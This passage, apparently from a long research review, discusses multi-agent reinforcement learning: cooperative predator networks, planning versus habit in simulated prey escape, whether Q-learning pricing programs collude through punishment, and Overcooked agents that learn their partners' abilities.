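The predators also faced human-controlled prey, which they had not trained against. Ten men in their early twenties each steered the prey with a joystick for 50 hunts per condition, against slow predators. The predators' success again rose with their number. The networks' internal activity was quite distinct from their activity against the trained prey, which suggests that the situations were unfamiliar. A lone predator occasionally stopped in one place, but teams rarely did. Testing against human-controlled prey is a form of stranger pairing, and the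 teams' success makes it unlikely that they had only memorised the habits of one opponent. The test was fairly easy, though, because the human players escaped less often than the trained prey did.

### Did the hunters learn anything about their partners?

In Nagoya University's press release, *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), Tsutsui said that the predators had learned to collaborate without complex mechanisms akin to theory of mind. Nobody built such a mechanism into them, but eLife's reviewers pointed out that a network with no explicit model of other agents may still have learned an implicit one in its weights.

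Tsutsui and colleagues replied that this was hard to check, and narrowed their claim. An earlier draft had contrasted their agents with hunters that share intentions or model one another's competence. In the published paper, they claim only that the agents lacked explicit mechanisms comparable to aspects of theory of mind. They also accepted a reviewer's point that the values in a Q-network implicitly model what other agents can do. For instance, the value a blocker assigns to waiting near the edge is high only if its partner usually drives the prey that way. This falls short of a model of another agent as defined earlier, because such a model has to change when the partner does, and a value that training has fitted to one partner would stay the same if a clumsier partner took over.

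In their reply, the researchers said the agents certainly do not infer mental states. They didn't test this, but the design makes it very plausible that the agents don't infer beliefs. Every agent sees the whole square, so none is ever mistaken about where another is, and tracking beliefs would not have helped the hunters. The networks also have no memory, so they couldn't store who saw what. Anticipating a partner's next action could help a blocker, however, and the current velocities contain much of the information needed to do so. The simulation therefore weakens the strong version of the older view much more than the milder one.

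The evidence from inside the networks doesn't settle the milder version. At each moment, the last hidden layer in each part of the network consists of 32 numbers. The researchers used t-SNE, which arranges such lists on a flat plot so that similar ones lie close together, and coloured each point by the distances between the predators and the prey. The colours separated clearly when the predators shared rewards, but not when rewards were individual. The distance from the partner to the prey was not an input, so the network had apparently computed it from the positions. That distance is only geometric information, but the plot can't rule out that the same 32 numbers also contain a prediction of the partner's next move.

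Hand-written predators provide better evidence that simple rules are enough. Tsutsui and colleagues wrote one predator that chases, approaches or takes shortcuts, and another that either chases or waits near the middle of the top or bottom edge. The rules switch depending on which predator is nearer the prey and how near it is. They report that this pair succeeded in 74.4 per cent of hunts against the trained prey, with map correlations of 0.60 and 0.20. Chasing and blocking can therefore arise from current positions and velocities alone. But they chose the waiting places by watching the trained predators, so the rules already contained part of the solution. As with the Pong controller, similar results also don't prove that the trained networks work the same way.

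Another check made the coloured pictures look less informative, because networks that act quite differently can evidently produce similar ones. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers trained two kinds of network to imitate the hand-written predators. The simpler kind chose the same action as the predator it imitated less than half the time, and the other kind about two-thirds of the time. Yet their pictures looked similar, and both separated by distance to some extent.

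The reviewers proposed two more direct tests, a probe and an intervention. A probe could test whether the 32 numbers encode a prediction of the partner's next move, much as researchers have probed kitchen agents for their partners' skill. An intervention could then alter that prediction to see whether the blocker moves to the other side. The researchers ran neither test. Instead they softened the draft's claim that the hunting decisions are "mediated by" representations of distance, and now say "related to".

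Testing the predators with unfamiliar partners would also help. The human players replaced the prey, but every predator always hunted with the partners it had trained with. An experimenter could pair the blocker with a frozen partner that drives the prey towards the opposite edge. If the blocker kept waiting in its usual place, it would be relying on a cached policy fitted to its old partner. If it changed sides, the result would be harder to interpret, because the blocker might have inferred the new partner's habits or might only be reacting to the prey's current position.

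### When planning pays in a chase

The hunts also provide little evidence about long horizons. The discount factor was 0.9, which one reviewer called "wildly low" because it makes agents care mainly about the next ten steps, or one second. A catch 3 seconds away counts for 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, of an immediate one. The reviewer didn't think the task needed longer foresight.

Whether foresight helps in a chase may depend on the terrain. Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied this from the prey's side in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*. Their simulated prey has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It heads for the prey 75 per cent of the time and moves at random otherwise. Obstacles block both animals' view.

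Before every move, the planning prey simulates up to 5,000 future states, using a correct map and model of how the predator chooses its moves. With four possible directions per move, this covers about six moves, but safety is at least fourteen moves away. The habit-based prey has a library of complete routes on which the planner survived. It picks one, favouring routes that have worked before, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

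Planning and habit did about equally well on open ground and in terrain packed with obstacles. Planning was clearly better only at intermediate levels of clutter, where open areas alternate with patches of cover. An earlier version of the work, *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), plotted average survival at each level of clutter on a scale from 10 to 50 per cent, so even prey that planned often died.

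MacIver explains in Northwestern University's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) that prey in the open can only run away, while prey in dense cover has few paths to choose from and can't see far. In patchy terrain, each move can hide the prey or expose it. The planning prey stayed out of sight by circling obstacles or moving back and forth behind one. It also needed to see far. When Mugan and MacIver cut its vision to five cells or fewer in the terrain with the most varied escape routes, it survived no more often than the habit-based prey with normal vision.

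Even in patchy terrain, prey didn't need to plan all the time. A hybrid prey followed stored routes through poorly connected areas, such as the edges of the grid, and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected open areas. In the 2019 version, Mugan and MacIver report that it used habit 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and that its survival rate was only 9 per cent lower than with constant planning.

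The comparison probably exaggerates what planning contributes. A cached policy can respond to where the predator is now, but the habit-based prey takes account of the predator at most once, when it picks a route. Mugan and MacIver chose stored routes so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge, but as a result their planner differs from the habit-based prey both in looking ahead and in responding to the predator during the run. A prey trained by Q-learning could also respond, by moving behind whichever bush was on the far side of the predator, and it might close much of the gap.

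Tsutsui and colleagues' hunters chase prey across an open square where everything is visible, and planning gave prey no advantage on that kind of terrain in Mugan and MacIver's simulations. The hunters' success without a built-in planner is therefore weak evidence about lions, which often hunt in patchy savanna, where planning helped most. Mugan and MacIver expect their result to hold for predators too, but they simulated planning only in prey because simulating it in both animals would have taken too much computing. Adding obstacles to the square would make a harder test, because a network without memory has no current position to use when its partner or prey is out of sight.

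## Pricing programs that seem to punish a rival for undercutting

Two shops that sell similar goods are rivals, unlike hunters on a team, who all gain when the prey is caught. Each shop can win customers by undercutting the other, and if neither does, buyers pay more. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, where each seller keeps its price up because the other would retaliate against a cut. Sellers can do this without communicating, but competition law typically targets explicit agreements.

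Regulators worry that pricing software could learn to collude by punishing rivals for undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing algorithms became widely available there in 2017. Market data include prices but not the programs that set them, so the debate about punishment has mostly concerned simulated sellers.

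### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The best-known simulation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer products of equal quality, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both choose a price at the same time. If a seller charges p and its rival charges p′, the seller's share of the potential buyers is

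q = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − p′)/0.25) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p − 1)·q. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither seller. At the competitive price, about 1.473, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, about 1.925, gives the two sellers the highest joint profit. They choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

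The formula shows why undercutting is tempting:

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Both fairly high | 1.775 | 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| One undercuts | 1.60 | 1.775 | 0.353 | 0.227 |

The seller that undercuts gains 0.031 for one period. If both sellers then charged the competitive price for one period, the undercutter would lose 0.099, about three times as much. A short price war would therefore deter a seller that expected one.

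Each seller learns by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. The state is the last pair of prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. In each state, the seller stores a value for each of the 15 prices. The sellers start by choosing at random, and the share of random choices shrinks towards zero. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took between several hundred thousand and several million periods.

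These sellers don't plan, because they only look up stored values in a table. The table has no hidden layers where learned look-ahead could develop, and a seller stores nothing about its rival except the rival's last price. Even a perfect punishment scheme would therefore be a cached policy. Researchers dispute whether the stored responses work as a threat.

Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers earned on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and measured prices instead of profits. Their collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

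index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The average was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of 1.473 + 0.668 × 0.452 = 1.775. Two sellers at that price earn about 86 per cent of the extra profit, so the two studies' results are close.

### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then forced one seller to undercut for a single period at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards both sellers followed their tables again.

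When one seller undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded to a cut by charging about 1.54 on average, whether the cut was large or small. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that had undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

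The seller that had undercut often lowered its price too as soon as it regained control, although the last price it had seen from its rival was still high. Calvano and colleagues took this to mean that it anticipated the punishment. But a stored value is enough to produce this behaviour, much as the guard robot sets off early for the door without predicting where its rival will be. If low prices usually followed an undercut in training, a low price may have acquired the highest value in that situation.

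Calvano and colleagues also considered whether the prices might simply be returning to a stable resting point. After small cuts, both sellers went below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argued that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a stable system settling back. This is a good argument against a smooth return, but a table can produce any sequence of prices on the way back, because neighbouring states need not have similar entries.

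### Attractors and basins

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs for 2 million steps each, then stopped their learning. As before, the rival responded to a forced price cut by lowering its own price (in 1,013 pairs), and prices returned to their earlier pattern (in 1,006).

With learning and random choices switched off, the last pair of prices determines the next pair. Suppose a forced cut produces the pair (1.62, 1.78). The tables might then give (1.54, 1.54), followed by (1.66, 1.70) and (1.78, 1.78). If both tables contain 1.78 for the state (1.78, 1.78), prices stay there. Since there are only 225 states, every sequence eventually repeats. An **attractor** is the price pair, or the cycle of price pairs, where a sequence ends up. Its **basin** is the set of starting states that lead to it.

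In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, a single attractor's basin contained all 225 states. Whatever an experimenter does to the prices of such a pair, they will come back. To find out how much of this was due to training, the researchers compared the trained pairs with pairs whose tables held random values:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| States in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
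| Exact return after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Even programs with random tables usually return to their earlier prices after a price cut, so a return is poor evidence of a punishment scheme. Training does make the return faster and more reliable, and prices more often return to a high level.

The audit also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival. In 960 pairs the rival still responded with a lower price, about 1.51 on average, before prices returned. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars, and that some programs settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punish departures from them.

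A human cartel would hardly retaliate against a member for raising its price, but a simple rule that deters undercutting can do so. Such a rule can also produce a single basin, so neither result rules out punishment. Suppose each seller charges 1.78 if both charged 1.78 or both charged 1.47 in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1.47. Any departure from 1.78, up or down, leads to one period at 1.47 and then a return to 1.78. All 225 states lead to the same attractor, and undercutting is unprofitable.

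This rule is a version of win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for repeated games that learning programs sometimes find. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a simpler market in which strategies are easier to interpret, and the most successful Q-learning programs learned win-stay, lose-shift and punished price cuts. The sellers in the audit need more direct tests of how they respond to particular opponents and whether undercutting them is profitable.

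### Opponents that punish, and opponents from other pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the frozen sellers against a scripted opponent that does punish undercutting. This opponent, known as grim trigger, keeps its price high until the other seller undercuts, and then charges the competitive price forever. Play began at a high price, so a frozen seller could keep cooperating just by leaving its price unchanged. But 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut within four periods and never returned to cooperation.

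Across nine scripted opponents, the average index was 0.155. The highest average, against the opponent that always charged the monopoly price, was only 0.22. The sellers evidently don't have a general rule for cooperating with an opponent that would punish them. With learning off, though, they couldn't discover what this opponent would do. A seller used to a different price might also have started in a state it had rarely met. The test therefore mainly shows that a seller's table contains little of use for states off its usual path, rather than how the seller responds to threats.

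The format of the table isn't the obstacle, because two hand-written punishment rules both fit in the same table of 225 states. One punishes for as long as the rival undercuts, and the other punishes permanently once the rival has undercut. The second rule doesn't need a longer memory, because the seller can check its own last price. If it charged the competitive price last time, it must already be punishing.

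Stranger pairing, which matches sellers that trained in different runs, separates what a seller has learned from what depends on its training partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 such pairs at random, the average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53.

Two sellers with sound punishment rules might also fail together if each had learned a different price and punished the other's price as a deviation. The researchers therefore looked at newly paired sellers that had settled on the same price with their old partners, and their index was just as low, at 0.138. Even sellers that have learned the same price can't return to it together, because the path back depends on both sellers' tables.

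Calvano and colleagues tried a similar exchange of partners in 2020 but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. They also concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair. Splitting up pairs of pricing programs might therefore lower prices for a while, but programs that keep learning can raise them again.

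### Does undercutting pay?

A threat deters only if carrying it out makes undercutting unprofitable. In the audit, the forced one-period price cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, after discounting, the seller gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 in later periods. This agrees with the original experiment.

But a seller could also depart from its usual price in other ways, such as by undercutting repeatedly or choosing a cut that its partner doesn't answer. To check all of these, the researchers computed each seller's **best response**, the course of action that earns most against the given, fixed behaviour of the other agent. Once they had fixed the partner's table, the problem had only one decision-maker and 225 known states. If f(s) is the price the partner charges in state s, the highest total profit V that the seller can get from that state satisfies

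V(s) = max over p of [ profit(p, f(s)) + 0.95 × V(p, f(s)) ]

The pair (p, f(s)) is also the next state. One standard way to solve such equations is to set V to zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the new V, and repeat until the values settle. The solution accounts for all the partner's future reactions.

On average, the best response earned 17.5 per cent more than the seller's actual play (median 16.2 per cent). Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports a similar result from a learning experiment, in which one program could learn to exploit a collusive rival whose strategy was held fixed. The program used a strategy more complex than a one-off undercut.

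A made-up case shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose a partner responds to a cut from 1.78 to 1.62 by charging 1.54, but its table happens to keep its price at 1.78 after a cut to 1.74. Then the seller can charge 1.74 in every period and earn about 4 per cent more than at 1.78. Someone who tested only the cut to 1.62 would wrongly conclude that undercutting is unprofitable.

An explicit planner with a copy of its partner's table would find such gaps, but a Q-learner finds them only if it tries the right prices in the right states often enough. As random choices become rarer, the pair stays close to its usual path and rarely or never retries much of the table. The sellers in the original experiment had tried each entry about 20 times on average through random choices alone, but many of those trials came early, while the rival was also choosing largely at random, so they provide little information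 about how the trained rival reacts.

If this explanation is right, prices should fall when the same amount of training has to cover more states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried finer sets of prices but kept training at 2 million steps. The average index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, which corresponds to roughly 37 per cent of the extra profit. Calvano and colleagues reported 70 per cent with 100 prices, but they trained until behaviour settled, which may account for much of the difference.

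### The case for genuine collusion

In the original experiment, both sellers played a best response during normal play in about half the sessions. Across all sessions, the average loss from imperfect responses during normal play was 0.2 per cent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a clever opponent would have very little scope to exploit a trained seller. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 17.5 per cent.

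Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check was narrower than it sounds. In their reading, it considers a seller that changes one price, starting from a state that occurs in normal play, and then returns to its own table. If so, it would miss any plan that needs several departures from the table in a row. Calvano and colleagues describe the check only as a comparison with best responses, so whether this explanation is right depends on how they carried out the check.

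The training also differed, in that the audit's main runs had a fixed length and the market restarted from random prices every 10,000 steps. The researchers separately trained five pairs with the original training method, without restarts and until behaviour was stable. The forced cut again set off a price war and lost money in all five pairs. Four of the five sellers undercut the punishing opponent, and the fifth never triggered its punishment. The best response still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Longer training evidently removes some of the opportunities to gain, but five pairs are too few to show how often it removes all of them.

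In a later note, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that some high prices in simulations come from poor learning. They call collusion genuine when sellers keep prices up because undercutting would bring retaliation, and spurious when sellers have not learned that undercutting is profitable. To compare the two, they simulated sellers of identical goods with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and varied how the sellers explored.

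One kind of pricing program started with estimates of what each price would earn that were all far too high. Each price it tried earned less than estimated, so it switched to another, without ever choosing at random. These programs ended up with high prices even when they had no memory of past prices or gave almost no weight to future profit. The threat of retaliation can't explain the high prices in either case, so this collusion was spurious.

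The other kind explored at random, as in the original experiment. Without memory, these sellers almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers with memory priced competitively when they gave future profits little weight, but earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when they gave them enough weight. Similarly, in the 2020 market, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent as the discount factor dropped to 0.35.

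This dependence on memory and patience is the best evidence that retaliation matters, because sellers that had missed the gain from undercutting should miss it whether or not they are patient. The test isn't clean, because the discount factor that sets patience also changes how fast Q-learning updates its estimates. The 2020 study found that the profit gain rose slightly again when patience fell further, and attributed this to the speed of learning.

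In the 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues also respond to the finding about price rises. They still regard such behaviour as genuine collusion because the grim trigger strategy punishes price rises too, but they find it puzzling that programs learn it by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because the sellers never try a profitable departure. They allow that retaliation may still stabilise prices against simple undercutting. Random exploration mostly produces isolated price cuts, which retaliation makes unprofitable, so the stored values may have come to favour high prices because of retaliation during training, even though a cleverer departure would have been profitable. Audits of frozen tables can't rule this out. To test it, an experimenter could overwrite a rival's entries so that it no longer responds to price cuts, then let the other seller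 go on learning. If that seller soon undercut, it would show that retaliation had been holding its price up.

Which remedies will work depends on why prices are high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) aims to prevent high prices by detecting and breaking up the punishment structure in learned policies. It relies on Calvano and colleagues' experiment to argue that such a structure exists. If prices are high because the sellers never test profitable price cuts, breaking up the retaliation may not lower them.

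The audit covers only table-based Q-learning with one demand formula, and its argument that every sequence of prices must repeat depends on a small number of states. Pricing programs built on neural networks may learn different kinds of responses. The original result also has practical limits. According to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026), Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

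### Lock-in when experimentation ends

Prices can also get stuck at a high level without retaliation. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves this for Q-learning sellers that experiment for a limited time and then always charge the price with the highest stored value.

Suppose every value in both tables starts at zero, and by chance both sellers charge 1.775 in every period of experimentation. After the first update in the state where both last charged 1.775, the value of charging 1.775 again is 0.15 × 0.322 = 0.048, while every other price still has a value of zero. When experimentation ends, each seller chooses 1.775 because it has the only positive value, and each repetition raises this value towards 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44. Undercutting would earn 0.353 in the next period, but neither seller has ever tried it. This is an example of **lock-in**, in which a price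 persists because the sellers have stopped collecting the experience that could change it.

The proof gives an explicit lower bound on the probability of lock-in by counting only the case in which everyone charges the same price throughout experimentation. With 15 prices and two sellers, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period is only 1 in 225. The same argument works for the competitive price, so it doesn't explain why the sellers in simulations so consistently end up above it. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the tables at the end of experimentation contain grim trigger, so lock-in and punishment can occur together.

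A related explanation is that the two sellers' estimates influence each other. Q-learning updates only the value of the action it has just taken, and because both sellers' profits depend on both prices, the errors in their estimates can become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. According to the summary of their result in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, high prices disappear if the programs update the values of all actions at every step. This requires information about what the other prices would have earned, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't have.

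### High prices without threats or mistakes

Sellers that make no such mistakes can also reach high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller commits to a learning program and a second seller then chooses how to price against it. The available prices are evenly spaced up to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. The monopoly price is therefore 1, while the competitive price is at most two steps above zero.

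The first seller uses a **no-regret** algorithm. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best fixed price, chosen in hindsight, in every round. Over T rounds, a no-regret algorithm keeps regret below a bound r(T) that grows more slowly than T, whatever the other seller does, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. This is a reasonable standard for a pricing program, and it involves no threat.

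If the second seller always charged 0.8, the learner would soon charge slightly less and take the whole market. But suppose the second seller draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, without looking at the learner's prices. If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, where the learner earns 0.25. If the learner settles there, the second seller wins the half of the rounds in which its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns an average of 0.125 per round overall. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

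The second seller can do better by choosing a different distribution of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices then stay at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, however finely spaced the available prices are. The fractions in their proofs are small, but their numerical evidence suggests that the true fraction is at least 2/e, or about 0.74.

These high prices can also be an equilibrium if the learner has a stronger guarantee, known as no swap regret. This means that the learner also couldn't have gained much in hindsight by replacing every use of one price with another, for example by charging 0.6 every time it had charged 0.7. The second seller can then draw its prices from a fixed distribution that leaves neither seller with an incentive to switch to another algorithm. The second seller can't retaliate, because it never reacts to the learner's prices, and neither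 seller is failing to optimise. This contradicts the view, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues trace to Calvano and colleagues among others, that high prices must come from either threats or mistakes.

The result depends on the two sellers using different kinds of program. When both use algorithms with no swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level. The learners in this result are also given the profit that every other price would have earned in each round, whereas the Q-learners get only the profit from the price they charged.

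## Kitchen agents that learn how good their partner is

The pricing programs mostly failed to keep prices high against unfamiliar rivals. An agent that has to work with strangers could do better by keeping track of what each one is like. Researchers often study this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soups. The best way to divide the work depends on what the other cook can do.

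Some cooking agents have a component built to model the partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, describes a separate network that learns from labelled examples to recognise intentions such as picking up an onion. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) left out any such component to see whether an agent rewarded only for cooking would still learn to record its partner's abilities.

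### A cook that assigns its partner's work

The agent is a recurrent network. It carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next as a memory. It trained for 15 million time steps with a model-free method and received a reward for each soup. Early in training, it also received rewards for useful actions such as putting onions in the pot.

The work consists of two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner is a frozen policy with two cooldowns, one for each subtask, which set how many time steps it must wait between actions. A partner with cooldowns of 0 and 10 prepares ingredients very fast and serves very slowly. The agent can't see the cooldowns. They were drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 during testing, so most test partners had a combination of speeds that was new to the agent.

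The agent also has an unusual action that sets its partner's subtask. A good agent would give each partner the subtask that partner is fast at and do more of the other one itself.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three baselines:

- A network without memory chose its actions from the current view of the kitchen alone.
- A recurrent network trained with a single partner.
- Another recurrent network trained with the full range of partners but could not assign their work. The researchers had its partners change subtask partway through, so that it could observe them at both.

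Across five kitchen layouts, the full agent earned more reward than the memoryless network and the network trained with one partner. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at. The researchers trained five networks for each layout and kept the best, so the results show what such training can produce, but not how reliably.

In a second experiment, the partner changed in the middle of an episode. The agent had trained with such changes at unpredictable times in half its episodes. The test began with a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving, and after 300 of 600 steps replaced it with one that was slow at preparing and fast at serving. The agent shifted its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving, and the rate of soup deliveries recovered.

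A third experiment used "blind" agents, which saw only their own square, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, ranging from fully competent to fully random, the blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average. A blind agent trained with only one partner delivered 5.8, and one without memory delivered 1.08.

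Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents also model their partners, but they base this on the agents' performance rather than on a probe of their hidden states. A simpler habit might also explain that performance. A cook that checks the pot and fetches an onion whenever there is no soup to collect will do more of the work when its partner is useless. It needs to remember what it just found at the pot, but not how competent its partner is.

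### What the hidden states contain

The researchers trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each subtask from the sighted agents' hidden states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three recurrent networks, and was highest for the full agent and lowest for the network that couldn't assign work.

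The network trained with one partner came in between, which is surprising because it had never needed to tell partners apart. This suggests that a memory of recent events in the kitchen carries some information about the partner's speed even when the network wasn't trained to collect it. The difference between the networks is therefore more informative than the probes' success, and it supports the main finding that agents encode their partner's abilities most strongly when they can use the information to allocate work.

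The rise in accuracy over time is weaker evidence that the agent gradually builds an estimate, because each probe received the average of all hidden states up to that point. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise. A partner with a cooldown of 4 acts about once every 5 steps, and one with a cooldown of 9 about once every 10. Over 100 steps, the number averages about 0.2 for the first partner and 0.1 for the second. A probe could read the partner's speed from that average even if the network never held an estimate of it.

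Some of the gap between the networks could also come from their behaviour. The full agent steers fast servers towards serving, so its hidden states would differ between partners even if they reflected only the subtask it had just assigned. The hidden states of the network without influence contain no such information. Forcing the same schedule of subtasks on every agent and then comparing the probes would test this explanation. Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested the probes on new episodes with the same partners, and they gave their comparison probe random numbers instead of the raw scene that Bush and colleagues used.

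The researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the agent's choices would change, so the probes don't establish whether the agent uses the information they detect. Its behaviour does show that it uses some stored information about the partner, because the assignments follow the speeds, which a single view of the kitchen doesn't reveal.

The stored information might be a lasting estimate of the partner's speed or something much cruder. A rule such as "if the partner has done nothing for four steps, give it the other subtask" would keep a partner with cooldowns of 2 and 8 mostly on its faster subtask. To test which the agent uses, an experimenter could take its hidden state from an episode with a fast server and insert it into an episode with a fast preparer. An agent that relies on a lasting estimate should then assign the partner to serving at once, while one that follows the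 four-step rule should wait for the partner to stall. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner.

The speeds are traits, and the study doesn't test whether the agent predicts its partner's next action or follows its beliefs.

### When it pays to learn about a partner

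The agent's own speed mattered as well as its control over the partner's work, because an agent that can do nearly everything itself gains little from knowing how good its partner is. Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the agent a cooldown of 2 on both subtasks because faster agents settled on a policy that ignored the partner's properties.

Variety among partners matters too. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) describes agents that had to spread out over different spots on a plane. Researchers could use a probe to decode the other agents' goals from each agent's hidden layers. But the agents learned to prefer particular spots during training, and they generalised poorly when the researchers replaced some of them with agents that had fixed goals. If everyone has a usual spot, an agent can know where the others are going without learning to infer it from their behaviour.

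*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes separate tests of removing the variety of opponents and removing the need to infer which kind of opponent an agent faced. The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent was another learning agent in half the training episodes and a simple program in the other half. The program had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

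These agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers told them who the opponent was, or trained them only against another learner, they ended up defecting against each other. In a separate test, an agent that had trained only against the simple programs moved towards the best response to each one within a single episode.

Weis and colleagues argue that agents with more information did worse because they already knew their opponent and so had no reason to learn to adapt during play. In their account, an agent that does adapt is open to pressure, because its opponent can behave in a way that makes cooperation the better reply, even on unfair terms. When two such agents put pressure on each other, both become more cooperative. Both a model-free method and one that simulates future play with a learned model led to cooperation, so the effect doesn't require an explicit planner.

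### Agents with prediction built in

An earlier study, *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues, 2019), tested how much a built-in prediction of the other player helps an agent. It compared an agent that learned only from reward with three that also learned to predict their opponent. The agents played five two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for 1,000 rounds at a time.

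Against opponents that always cooperated or always chose greedily, all four agents earned about the same, though the predictors usually settled into a stable strategy sooner. So a good score in such a game isn't evidence that an agent models its opponent.

Prediction sometimes hurt performance. In Battle of the Exes, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1 if they choose different options, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. The reward-only agent beat the predictors in this game when the opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. One predictor was wrong almost half the time. Freire and colleagues explain that the predictors did not consider their own last move, which determines what tit-for-tat does next.

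Even a correct prediction could lead to a low reward. One of the predictors always played the best reply to the move it expected. In Battle of the Exes, its reward-only partner was quicker to claim the option worth 4. The predictor correctly expected this and took the option worth 1, round after round.

In a version with simulated robots that drove towards their chosen option, the same predictor could change course when the opponent headed somewhere unexpected. Its errors against tit-for-tat fell sharply, so feedback during the round made up for a poor initial forecast. Freire and colleagues conclude that agents with prediction perform better overall, but their results show a greater advantage in how quickly play becomes stable than in how much the agents earn.

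How an agent uses a prediction also depends on its goals. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports that agents cooperated only modestly more when they were better at inferring an opponent's traits, and that the weight they gave to the opponent's interests had a larger effect.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues for an explicit model of the partner because it can carry over from one task to another. The paper separates a partner's abilities from its preferences. For example, a person who leaves a heavy object to a household robot may be unable to lift it or may have other plans. The agent makes several guesses about its partner's abilities, simulates how the team would have done the last task under each guess, and favours the guesses whose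 simulations match what happened.

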